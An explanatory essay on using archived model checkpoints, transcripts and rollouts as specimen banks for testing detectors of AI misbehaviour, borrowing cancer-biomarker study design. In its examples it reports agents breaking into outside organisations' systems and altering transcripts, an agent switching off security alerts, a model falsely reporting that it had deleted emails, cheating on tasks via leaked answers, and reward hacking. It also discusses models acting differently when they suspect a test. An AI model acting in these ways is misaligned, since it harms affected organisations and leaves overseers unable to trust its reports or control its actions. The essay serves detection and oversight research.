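# Archived model checkpoints and transcripts as specimen banks for testing detectors of AI misbehaviour

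## What a specimen bank is and why detectors of AI misbehaviour need one

A specimen bank is a store of samples that researchers collect before they know what they will need them for. Cancer researchers often use blood, which they take from thousands of healthy volunteers and freeze. When some of the volunteers fall ill years later, researchers can try a new test on blood taken before the illness showed. AI developers can similarly keep copies of their models and records of how those models trained and worked. If a model turns out to have misbehaved, researchers can run a new detector on the older material to see whether it would have detected the misbehaviour sooner than people did.

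### The design in cancer research

*Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) sets out a five-phase sequence that cancer researchers have widely adopted. A biomarker is something measurable in the body, such as a protein in the blood, that tends to differ between people with a disease and people without it. In phase 1, researchers compare tumour tissue with healthy tissue to look for possible biomarkers. In phase 2, they develop a test for a promising biomarker in something easy to collect, usually blood or urine, and check that it separates cancer patients from people without cancer. In phase 3, they run the test on stored specimens. In phase 4, doctors screen living people, send those who test positive for a full diagnosis, and count how many have cancer. Phase 5 is a trial, ideally randomised, of whether screening reduces deaths.

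A good phase 2 result does not show how early a marker rises. The patients already have established disease, and their blood samples date from about the time of diagnosis. A marker that rises only in the last weeks before symptoms would pass such a study, and so would one that rises three years earlier. Researchers cannot tell the two apart because they have no blood from three years earlier.

Phase 3 supplies that blood through a retrospective longitudinal study, which tests a detector on specimens that researchers collected over time, before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers follow a group of apparently healthy people whose specimens they have stored under a fixed protocol. The members who develop cancer become the cases, and researchers choose the controls from those who stay free of cancer over a set follow-up period. They run the new test on specimens from both and sort the cases'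 results by the time between the blood draw and the diagnosis. A marker that separates cases from controls only near diagnosis has little use in screening, but one that separates them months or years before symptoms may be worth trying on living people.

Pepe and colleagues illustrate this with prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate releases into the blood. Their specimens came from participants in a trial of beta-carotene and retinol. They fixed the false-positive rate at 5%, meaning that one in twenty men without prostate cancer would test positive. PSA then detected roughly 80% of cancers in blood taken at diagnosis, 60% in blood taken two years earlier and 40% in blood taken four years earlier. A phase 2 study would have produced only the 80% figure. Markers commonly lose some accuracy in blood taken longer before diagnosis, and the review *Ovarian cancer screening*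 reports this loss for every marker in one large comparison.

The Early Detection Research Network (EDRN), the US National Cancer Institute programme whose work prompted the five phases, has since added rules for collecting the specimens. Under EDRN's *Five-Phase Approach and Prospective specimen collection, Retrospective Blinded Evaluation Study Design*, researchers enrol cases and controls before diagnosis and under the same conditions, and collect and process every sample identically. If the cases' blood comes from a surgical clinic and the controls' blood from a blood bank, a test can score well by detecting a difference in collection that has nothing to do with cancer. The rules are expensive to follow. About 0.5% of a screening population has colon cancer, so EDRN calculates that researchers must enrol 20,000 people to get 100 cancers.

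### The AI vocabulary

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them at one point in training or at release. Saving a model every thousand steps of a 50,000-step training run produces fifty checkpoints. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a model during training, such as repairing a faulty program, from opening the file to receiving a score for the repair. A transcript is the stored text of one run, including whichever prompts, reasoning, tool calls (the commands a model sends to other software) and outputs the developer kept. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its stored transcripts for further cases after learning of four security incidents.

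Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. A model computes many thousands of them when it processes the word "password", but the transcript doesn't include them. Developers who have kept the checkpoint and the text can usually compute them again. "Specimen" means any stored checkpoint, rollout, transcript or log on which someone can run a detector later.

A detector is any procedure that scores a model or a record of its behaviour for signs of misbehaviour. Some detectors, usually called monitors, read text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the now common practice of having one language model review another's actions, written reasoning, or both. Other detectors work on a model's activations. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that researchers train to distinguish between patterns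 of activations, such as those that occur when a model answers truthfully and those that occur when it lies.

A detector should be judged on two rates together: the true-positive rate, which is the share of cases it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of controls it flags. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports both for a detector of emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to behave badly across many subjects after further training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The researchers gave four models further training in 24 runs, half on dangerous data and half on matched harmless data, and scored checkpoints along the way. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous once its score on a standard measure of misalignment passed 6%. One version of the detector flagged 90 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints (about 94%) and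 7 of the 216 safe ones (about 3%). Another version flagged all 33 of the Mistral model's dangerous checkpoints but also all 45 of its safe ones, so both rates were 100% for that model.

### From patients to models

With these terms, most parts of the cancer study have a counterpart in AI.

| Cancer study | AI study |
|---|---|
| Donor | A model, or a single run of one |
| Dated blood sample | A dated checkpoint, rollout, transcript or log |
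| Marker test | Detector |
| Start of the tumour | Onset: the first recorded act of the misbehaviour |
| Diagnosis | Discovery date: the day people first learned of it |
| Healthy control | A specimen from a model or run in which nobody has found the misbehaviour |

AI archives differ from medical specimen banks in several ways, and one of the differences favours AI. Stored blood gets used up in testing. Pepe and colleagues call the specimens for rare cancers "particularly precious" and want the field to agree on how good a marker must be to move on to the next phase. Any number of laboratories can copy a checkpoint, run it without using it up, and give it prompts that nobody had thought of when the developer saved it. A transcript is closer to blood because, although researchers can copy it freely, they cannot recover anything the developer failed to record.

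AI models are often related to one another, whereas the statistics of a cancer study rely on one man's prostate cancer being nearly independent of the next man's. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a detector that works on both has passed closer to one test than two. Checkpoints from a single training run are even more closely related, like repeated blood draws from one patient. The 312 checkpoints in the emergent-misalignment study came from 24 runs on four models, so anyone who treats them as 312 separate patients will be far too confident in the result. An archive may hold millions of transcripts from only a handful of unrelated models, and no developer can enrol 20,000 unrelated frontier models.

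A tumour grows, so blood drawn later comes from a sicker person. A model changes in a similar way during training, and an earlier checkpoint records an earlier state. After release, however, a model's weights usually stay fixed until the developer replaces them. Two transcripts produced three months apart by the same released model therefore come from the same weights, though the later one may record a situation that brought out a tendency the model had all along.

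Deception in AIs is also harder to diagnose than cancer, which a biopsy can usually confirm or rule out. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

### Why staged misbehaviour is not enough

Most tests of detectors so far have used staged misbehaviour. Researchers write a scenario that tempts a model to cheat or lie, or deliberately train a model to behave badly, and then see whether the detector detects the misbehaviour. This lets them know which specimens are bad and make as many as they like. But it mostly corresponds to phase 2 work in medicine, where the patients are already known to be ill. A high score doesn't show how well the detector would do on a model that nobody yet suspects.

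A second difficulty, which has no good medical parallel, is that the model may work out that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at noticing signs of a test, such as inconsistent responses from tools, synthetic data or obstacles that look planted. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

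A model can notice that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic measures how often this awareness affects what a model does, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings tied the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on those choices.

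It is hard to guess whether a model will behave better or worse when it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government, was concerned about the more expected case, in which the model behaves better. Neither of two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its test scenarios, but the institute could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had affected their behaviour. OpenAI, however, reports that models that often reason about the test itself, a habit it calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The tests were still useful, because models that did better on them tended to do better in real use too.

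Detector builders face a danger similar to that of the surgical clinic and the blood bank. Suppose researchers train a probe on activations from staged deception and take their honest examples from ordinary use. If the model suspects a test in nearly all of the staged runs but few of the ordinary ones, the probe can separate the two groups almost perfectly by detecting that suspicion. It would then miss deception in a real job, where the model has no reason to suspect a test. Using staged runs for the honest examples too removes this shortcut, but the score still only measures how well the probe works when the model suspects a test.

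Records of natural behaviour avoid much of this. A transcript of real work, or a rollout from ordinary training, shows what a model did when nobody had set up the situation to catch it misbehaving. Such records do contain failures. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents (a model that carries out tasks on its own) switched off security alerts during internal work after interpreting a user's instruction too broadly. The company also counts flags for misalignment across the steps of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Re-running a saved model doesn't fully replace a natural record, because the re-run is itself a new test. When OpenAI has models continue real conversations using simulated tools, inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

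Natural records have their own gaps. OpenAI points out that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next, and that work inside an AI company differs from work elsewhere. Serious failures are also rare and may take long observation to find. This is the main argument for a bank, because a developer cannot count on natural misbehaviour occurring when a new detector is ready to test, and so must already have kept examples. New detectors will probably be necessary, because Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the newest models, some faster than they had expected.

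### Recognising misbehaviour and forecasting it

An "early" alarm can come after misbehaviour begins but before anyone discovers it, or before the misbehaviour begins at all. Suppose that an agent first tampers with a log on 3 March (the onset) and its developer finds out on 10 June (the discovery date). A detector that would have flagged a transcript on 20 March has a lead time, the interval from first alarm to discovery, of 82 days. It has detected misbehaviour that was already in the record but that people had overlooked. A detector that would have raised the alarm on 20 February has a lead time of 110 days, but it has made a forecast, because the tampering began 11 days after the alarm.

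Recognition is easier to test than prediction, because a person can read the flagged transcript and see whether the misbehaviour is there. An alarm raised before the misbehaviour begins cannot be checked this way. It may reflect a real tendency in the model, or it may be a false alarm on a model that happened to misbehave later. Only a comparison with many similar models that never misbehaved can distinguish the two.

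The cancer studies are a better guide to recognition than to forecasting. Pepe and colleagues describe phase 3 as a test for preclinical disease, which is present but not yet diagnosed. Many of the men whose PSA was high four years before diagnosis presumably already had a tumour. Forecasting is closer to a genetic test for cancer risk, which estimates the chance that someone will develop the disease.

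The choice of aim also affects how alarms are scored. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* counts checkpoints from a dangerous run as safe until the run crosses the 6% threshold, so it scores an alarm one checkpoint before the crossing as a false positive. This is reasonable for a detector meant to recognise misalignment, but a developer who wanted a forecast would count the same alarm as a success.

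## What each kind of stored record lets a later detector measure

The stored records limit which detectors researchers can run. A monitor needs text, while a probe needs activations, the values a network computes at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads. With a stored model, researchers can also run a behavioural test by giving it new tasks and scoring what it does. With two checkpoints, they can give both the same input and compare their outputs or activations.

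| Specimen | Monitor | Probe | Behavioural test | Comparison of two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with reasoning | Yes | With the checkpoint that wrote it | No | No |
| Transcript without reasoning | On actions and outputs only | Unreliable, because part of the text is missing | No | No |
| Training rollout with its reward | Yes, on the work and the reward together | With the checkpoint from that step or one close to it | No | No |
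| Released checkpoint | On new transcripts it produces | On new or replayed text | Yes | With a second checkpoint |
| Intermediate checkpoint | On new transcripts it produces | On new or replayed text | Yes, for tasks it can already attempt | With an earlier or later checkpoint |
| Stored activations | No | At the layers and tokens kept | No | If both models read the same text |
| Task environment | No | No | With a checkpoint | With two checkpoints |

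Investigators of one incident had transcripts but no model to run. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the report by METR, an independent evaluator that investigated. METR had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. So nobody could replay the transcripts through that model or run a probe on it. METR also found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even with the model, replaying an altered transcript would produce activations for text the model never processed.

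### Transcripts and rollouts

Written reasoning can reveal how a model reached a result that looks innocent in the finished work. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, includes an audit of 500 successful runs on a test of command-line tasks. Four of the runs contain the word "Jackpot", and an automated judge flagged all four for cheating. In each, the agent carried out the required procedure itself but succeeded only because it had found leaked information about the answer, which a reader of the final files alone could easily have missed.

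Even when a transcript lacks the model's reasoning, a monitor can check the model's claims against what its tools returned. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine models working on simulated everyday tasks. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Omissions are harder to judge, because the auditor must establish that the model already knew the fact it left out. *AgentDecept* therefore kept every event in order and treated a command's result as known to the model only from the next turn. The transcript must also mark which text came from the tools, since another model wrote fake tool outputs into its own reply. These checks can show that a report was misleading, but not whether the model meant to mislead.

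A training rollout also includes the reward, the score the attempt received. With both the attempt and its reward, a monitor can look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking from activations. A developer could run similar probes on old rollouts, but may not have saved a checkpoint from the step that produced them. The developer might have to run a rollout from step 1,450 through the checkpoint from step 1,000 or 2,000.

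The nearest checkpoint may be good enough. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared reinforcement-learning checkpoints with their base models. Activations for the same prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The base models had at most 32 billion parameters (weights), and a long training run on a frontier model could change the activations more.

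### Checkpoints and task environments

A released checkpoint allows the widest range of new tests, but it cannot show what the model did in deployment, because that also depended on the users and tools the model encountered.

Intermediate checkpoints can help show when in training a change appeared. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares 21 public checkpoints from seven model families at three stages: after the first training on general text, after further training on example answers, and after training on preferences or rewards. Such comparisons require knowing which checkpoint each model was trained from. Two base versions of InternLM2 are public, but the fine-tuned version was trained from only one of them. The other had additional pretraining, and anyone who compared the fine-tuned model with it would mistake some effects of that pretraining for effects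 of fine-tuning.

A detector that works on one checkpoint might fail on the next because the model's internal representation has changed. Tsatsos tested this by training probes for harmful requests on four base models and applying them, unchanged, to two successors of each. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. If rotation by θ were the only change, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between the two groups. For the four successors trained on a stronger model's reasoning, that share would be 0.82 to 0.86, but the probes kept 0.88 to 0.98.

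Accuracy hardly changed either. Tsatsos measured it by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen unsafe prompt above a randomly chosen safe one. On the main test set, AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This is encouraging for running one probe across a series of checkpoints, but AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. If every score rises by the same amount, AUC stays the same while an alarm with a fixed threshold goes off more often. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so part of what carried over was sensitivity to alarming language.

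A task environment consists of the files, tools, simulated services and scoring code around a task. Researchers who have both the environment and the model checkpoint can repeat a run and change one thing. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after getting a conflicting instruction from an apparent authority at the start. When they delayed the instruction to turn 2, the model deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs. The rate would probably have fallen somewhat even without the delay, because they had chosen tasks on which the model had already deceived the user once. Environments that include the live internet are harder to preserve, because pages an agent used may later change or disappear.

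### How replay works

Replay recomputes the activations that a model had when it produced a transcript. It has five steps:

1. Load the weights that produced the transcript, in the same numerical format.
2. Rebuild the exact sequence of tokens. This includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the user's messages, the model's reasoning, the tool outputs and the markers between them.
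3. Run the sequence through the network without generating anything new. In standard language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the network can process the whole transcript at once.
4. Read the activations at the layer and tokens that the probe uses. For one token at one layer, they form a list of numbers, x.
5. Apply the probe. A linear probe computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

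The fifth step scores each token, and researchers then have to combine those scores into one for the transcript. Zhang and colleagues use the highest score among the tokens that the model wrote.

Transcripts can also be replayed through a different model from the one that wrote them. In one study, the open model GLM-4.7-Flash processed Gemini's transcripts, and a probe on GLM's activations caught 57% of the runs with false claims at a threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns. This can work as a detector when the original model's weights are unavailable. But because the activations come from GLM processing Gemini's text, they cannot reveal anything Gemini computed but didn't write.

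### What has to match

A mistake early in the sequence affects the activations for every token after it. If the developer has dropped the reasoning or the system prompt, replay computes activations for a conversation that never took place. Tool outputs must come from the record, because the same command may return a different result today. Keeping the token numbers as well as the text also prevents errors, because different tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) divide the same sentence differently. The smallest model in *K2-Horizon* has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, compared with about 251,000 for the others, and needs more tokens for the same text.

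Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and *K2-Horizon* comes with 23 builds compressed this way. A compressed model computes slightly different activations from the original, so researchers need to know which build produced the transcript.

Even with identical weights and tokens, two runs can differ. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of that batch can change the order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists the type of graphics processor (GPU), the driver and the software library as causes of variation. Special low-level code can remove the effect of batching and make repeated outputs identical to the last bit, at least on a fixed system.

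Researchers have measured this drift mostly in model outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) runs models under 12 configurations and three numerical formats, and records how much their accuracy and the probability of their preferred next token vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also compares token probabilities, which can shift even when the text stays the same. Comparing probabilities suits replay better than comparing finished texts. During generation, one rounding difference can change a word, and everything after it may then diverge. Replay fixes the words in advance, so errors cannot build up in that way, though a small one could still push a borderline score over the threshold.

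Rounding may cause larger jumps in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The largest K2-Horizon model chooses 8 of 192 experts in most layers. If the eighth and ninth candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them and send the token through different weights. Researchers can check for this by replaying a transcript under several configurations and measuring how much the probe's scores change. If the developer saved token probabilities during the original run, researchers can also compare them with the replayed ones.

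### What storage costs

Activations take up far more space than the text and weights that produce them. The table's figures are for a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 100 layers and 16,384 activations per layer for each token. The activation figures include only each layer's output, stored at 2 bytes per number, and the text figures are based on about 4 bytes per token. Storage prices vary with provider and access speed, so the last column uses an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month.

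| Item | Calculation | Size | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, weights only | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB | $40 |
| One checkpoint with optimiser state | 1 trillion × 14 bytes | 14 TB | $280 |
| Activations for one token | 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes | 3.3 MB | Under 1 cent |
| Activations for a 100,000-token transcript | 100,000 × 3.3 MB | 330 GB | $6.60 |
| Text of that transcript | 100,000 × 4 bytes | 0.4 MB | Under 1 cent |

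A developer needs the optimiser state to resume training exactly where it stopped. For each 2-byte weight, a common method also stores a more precise copy and two running averages, at 4 bytes each, for a total of 14 bytes. Replay and behavioural tests need only the weights.

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 379 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 758 GB, exactly the size listed for its final weights. The model has 61 layers of width 6,144, so its activations would take up about 0.75 MB per token, or 75 GB for a 100,000-token transcript. Activations from ten such transcripts would take up almost as much space as the weights. The report also lists Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, whose weights would take up 5.6 TB at the same precision.

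The gap widens as the archive grows. A million transcripts like the one in the table would contain about 0.4 TB of text, which would cost $8 a month to store at the assumed price. Their activations would fill about 330,000 TB and cost $6.6 million a month. For comparison, all the public models and data on Hugging Face from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, total nearly 2,000 TB (Ai2, 2026).

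Recomputing activations usually takes little processing time. For the largest K2-Horizon model, a pass over 100,000 tokens takes very roughly 10 quadrillion arithmetic operations, or a few seconds on a server with eight modern AI processors. A developer who keeps the text and weights can recompute activations for the few transcripts that turn out to matter.

Storing activations makes more sense when the weights will not remain available. Keeping one layer instead of 100 cuts storage for the transcript in the table to 3.3 GB, but the developer has to guess which layer a future detector will need. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the best layer for Tsatsos's probe ranged from 27 to 45, depending on the prompts in the training set.

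### A detector newer than the models it reads

Tools that translate activations into text show why the choice of record matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in text and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. They trained the two together, rewarding a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. In the versions they evaluated, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

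The models studied included Claude Haiku 3.5, which Anthropic released in 2024, well before the method existed. This was possible because Anthropic still had the weights. Old transcripts alone would not have been enough, because both parts of the translator start as copies of the model under study. Activations saved from one layer would also have been too little, because the translator needs many activations to train on and reads only the layer it was built for.

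The method also helped explain a fault in early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. But the descriptions can get details wrong. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might include a king who isn't in the text. A claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true, so a single alarming phrase is weak evidence of misbehaviour.

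Tools like this are becoming more important as written reasoning reveals less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For such models, a bank that holds only transcripts may miss much of what a later detector would need.

### Public checkpoint collections

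Most researchers outside the large AI companies depend on public checkpoints. Pythia, a 2023 suite of models, became a standard resource for studying how models change during training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: one before training, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. But according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest Pythia model does little better than guessing on a broad multiple-choice test and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which is too few for a long agent transcript.

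Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, brings the same approach to newer designs. It has five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, mostly 1,000 steps apart. The models can process up to 64,000 tokens at once. All five are base models, so anyone who wants to study reward hacking in them must first train them with reinforcement learning.

Ai2's Olmo 3 models are larger, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and have already had such training. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes the November 2025 release as covering the whole path from raw data to finished model, including reinforcement learning. A month later, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, for which it had trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

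The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change. *Learning to Read Out*, which needed many checkpoints from around step 1,000, excluded Olmo 3 because it has none between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first stage, and SmolLM3 because its checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart. Later stages can also have few checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used all seven released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct model. A collection with many checkpoints from early training may therefore have few from the stages where researchers would look for reward hacking.

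*K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, comes closest to a public specimen bank for a capable agent. It provides 380 checkpoints from every training stage of its six models, including 68 from the largest. Those 68 would take up about 52 TB if each is as big as the final weights. The audit found natural cases of cheating by the largest model, so researchers could test a new detector on its earlier checkpoints and look for when the tendency appeared. The release includes training logs but does not list stored reinforcement-learning rollouts, so researchers would probably have to generate new transcripts at each stage.

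## Choosing cases and controls from the archive

A developer with millions of stored runs cannot label them all by hand, so any test of a detector has to use a selection of them. A poor selection can make a useless detector look accurate. Cancer researchers have the same problem with stored blood, and EDRN's PRoBE design (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation) gives them rules for avoiding it.

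### The rules in cancer research

Under PRoBE, researchers first decide who would take the test in practice and enrol people from that population. They store specimens and wait to learn who falls ill, as in any phase 3 study. Then they draw cases and controls at random from those enrolled and send their specimens to a laboratory without saying which are cases. They match the results to the outcomes only after the laboratory has finished.

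A marker tested on one hospital's patients may do worse on the general public, so researchers enrol people from the population that would be screened. Collecting specimens before the outcome is known ensures that cases and controls are handled the same way. Selecting cases and controls at random prevents spectrum bias, which arises when researchers pick textbook cases and unusually healthy controls. Technicians aren't told the diagnosis, so they can't read a borderline result to fit it. Researchers must also settle the test beforehand, including any formula that combines several measurements, because a formula chosen for its success on one set of specimens tends to do worse on the next.

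They also decide in advance which true-positive and false-positive rates are acceptable, which depends on what a positive result leads to. For ovarian cancer screening, one proposal is a false-positive rate of at most 2% and a true-positive rate of at least 20% a year before diagnosis. For a test that would spare some women with suspicious breast lesions a biopsy, researchers wanted to catch 98% of invasive cancers but would accept a false-positive rate of 75%, because all these women currently have the biopsy. Similarly, an alarm that sends a transcript to a human reader can have a higher false-positive rate than one that shuts an agent down.

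Drawing cases and controls from one larger group in this way is called nested case-control sampling, and it loses little accuracy. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started with 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein and repeatedly drew smaller samples, with one to four controls per case. Positive results on a common blood test were correct 30% of the time in the full group and typically 30% in the samples, though results varied more when there were fewer controls. In AI, the method would mainly save people time reading transcripts.

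Baker, Kramer and Srivastava (2002), in *Markers for early detection of cancer*, give guidelines for these studies that add several points:

- Report true-positive and false-positive rates instead of an odds ratio. A test with rates of 80% and 1% has an odds ratio of 396, while epidemiologists often consider 3 large.
- Use cases that came to light through symptoms. Screening also finds tumours that would never have caused trouble, and counting them can inflate the true-positive rate.
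- Choose controls with the same mix of other conditions as the people who would be screened. Bronchitis, for example, might set off a test for lung cancer.
- Consider combinations of markers and changes over time, and check any resulting rule on specimens that played no part in developing it.
- Include at least 70 cases and 110 controls in each of the training, test and validation samples.

### The unit and the population

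The first decision for an AI archive is what to count as one case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six came from the same test and affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents. A test of a monitor that reads transcripts would have six cases, but the monitor could catch four of them by recognising a single scenario. A behavioural test of which models are prone to such access would have only three cases, one for each model involved, and all three models belong to the same family.

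The unit used as a case or control should depend on what the alarm would trigger. If it would stop a run, the unit is the run, and if it would delay a release, the unit is the checkpoint. Either way, researchers should keep closely related specimens in the same set when they divide the archive into development and test sets. METR (2025) groups the 403 tasks in MALT, its collection of labelled agent transcripts, into 86 families, so MALT can be divided this way.

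A model may have many dated specimens, so researchers also have to choose among them. *Tasks and Experiences of the Prospective, Longitudinal, Multicenter MoMar (Molecular Markers) Study* describes a search for early markers of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The researchers used the last blood sample taken before each patient's diagnosis. Researchers studying checkpoints could likewise start with the last one saved before the discovery date and then work backwards.

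The MoMar participants had all been exposed to asbestos. Similarly, Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have reached the internet. A run without network access could not have become a case, so adding millions of such runs as controls would probably lower the measured false-positive rate without improving the detector. However, Anthropic's runs were security tests without the safeguards it applies to released models, so a detector meant for ordinary customer traffic needs controls from that traffic.

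Monitors can mistake an agent's honest failures for misbehaviour. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had an agent check orders against delivery records and gave it a completion score that it could inflate. Honest mistakes could also push the score above the agent's real progress. One small monitor caught 13 of 14 attempts to manipulate the score but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures and 4 of 9 honest successes, so its false alarms were not limited to failures. A more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 of the 14 attempts and flagged one honest failure. Agents often fail, so a control group of only successful runs would give little idea of how many false alarms to expect.

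### When a run counts as a control

A run with no known misbehaviour may simply not have been examined. Anthropic announced three incidents in July 2026, the earliest of which dated from April. A fourth took place in January, but nobody discovered it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A study that chose its controls in July could have used that January run as a control. A one-year follow-up period would have covered all four incidents.

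Waiting is less useful for AI runs than for patients, however, because a finished run never develops symptoms. Its misbehaviour is discovered only if someone searches the transcript or an outsider complains, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The definition of a control should therefore include a search as well as a waiting period. Anthropic later searched a far larger set of transcripts for internet access and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The remaining transcripts are now better controls for a detector of unauthorised access, but no better for a detector of, say, false reports to users.

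METR divides MALT's controls into 1,014 harmless runs that people reviewed and 8,229 that are only presumed harmless, with an estimated labelling error of 6%. At that rate, about 490 of the presumed harmless runs would be mislabelled, nearly three times the roughly 170 natural cases in the collection. METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed runs, because undiscovered cases among the controls distort the measured rates.

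A model or series of checkpoints that has behaved well so far can still misbehave later, so controls need to be selected by their status on a given date. *Lipids, apolipoproteins, carbohydrates, and risk of hematological malignancies*, a Swedish study of blood cancers, drew 25 controls for each case from people who were free of cancer on the day of that patient's diagnosis. Someone who fell ill later could still serve as a control for an earlier case. Likewise, a model that first misbehaved in September could be a control for a case discovered in June. Excluding it would use knowledge that nobody had in June, and the control group would then contain fewer models that later misbehaved than the group the detector would have been run on at the time.

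### What to match on

Matching means choosing controls that resemble the cases in some respect, such as the prompt, so that a detector cannot succeed by picking up an irrelevant difference. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most of the eight earlier probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true one followed a normal prompt, so a probe could have separated them using the prompt alone.

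The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play prompt. One probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44, both worse than guessing, although two others hardly changed. The shared prompt wasn't the only difference, because a true answer now also went against the role the model had been told to play. Still, anyone who had seen only the first result would have chosen badly among these probes. One part of *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, addresses the problem by pairing an honest and a reward-hacking continuation of each of 50 prompts.

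Matching controls to cases too closely hides the differences a detector relies on. Suppose that agents which break into a forbidden system usually do so after many failed attempts at the permitted route, and that a detector works by measuring this persistence. If researchers give each case a control with the same length and the same number of failed commands, they remove that difference, and the detector will score close to chance. A sensible rule is to match on what was fixed before the run began, such as the task, the prompt, the tools and the model version. Length is harder to classify because it depends on both the task and what the model did. Researchers can leave it unmatched and report results separately for short and long runs.

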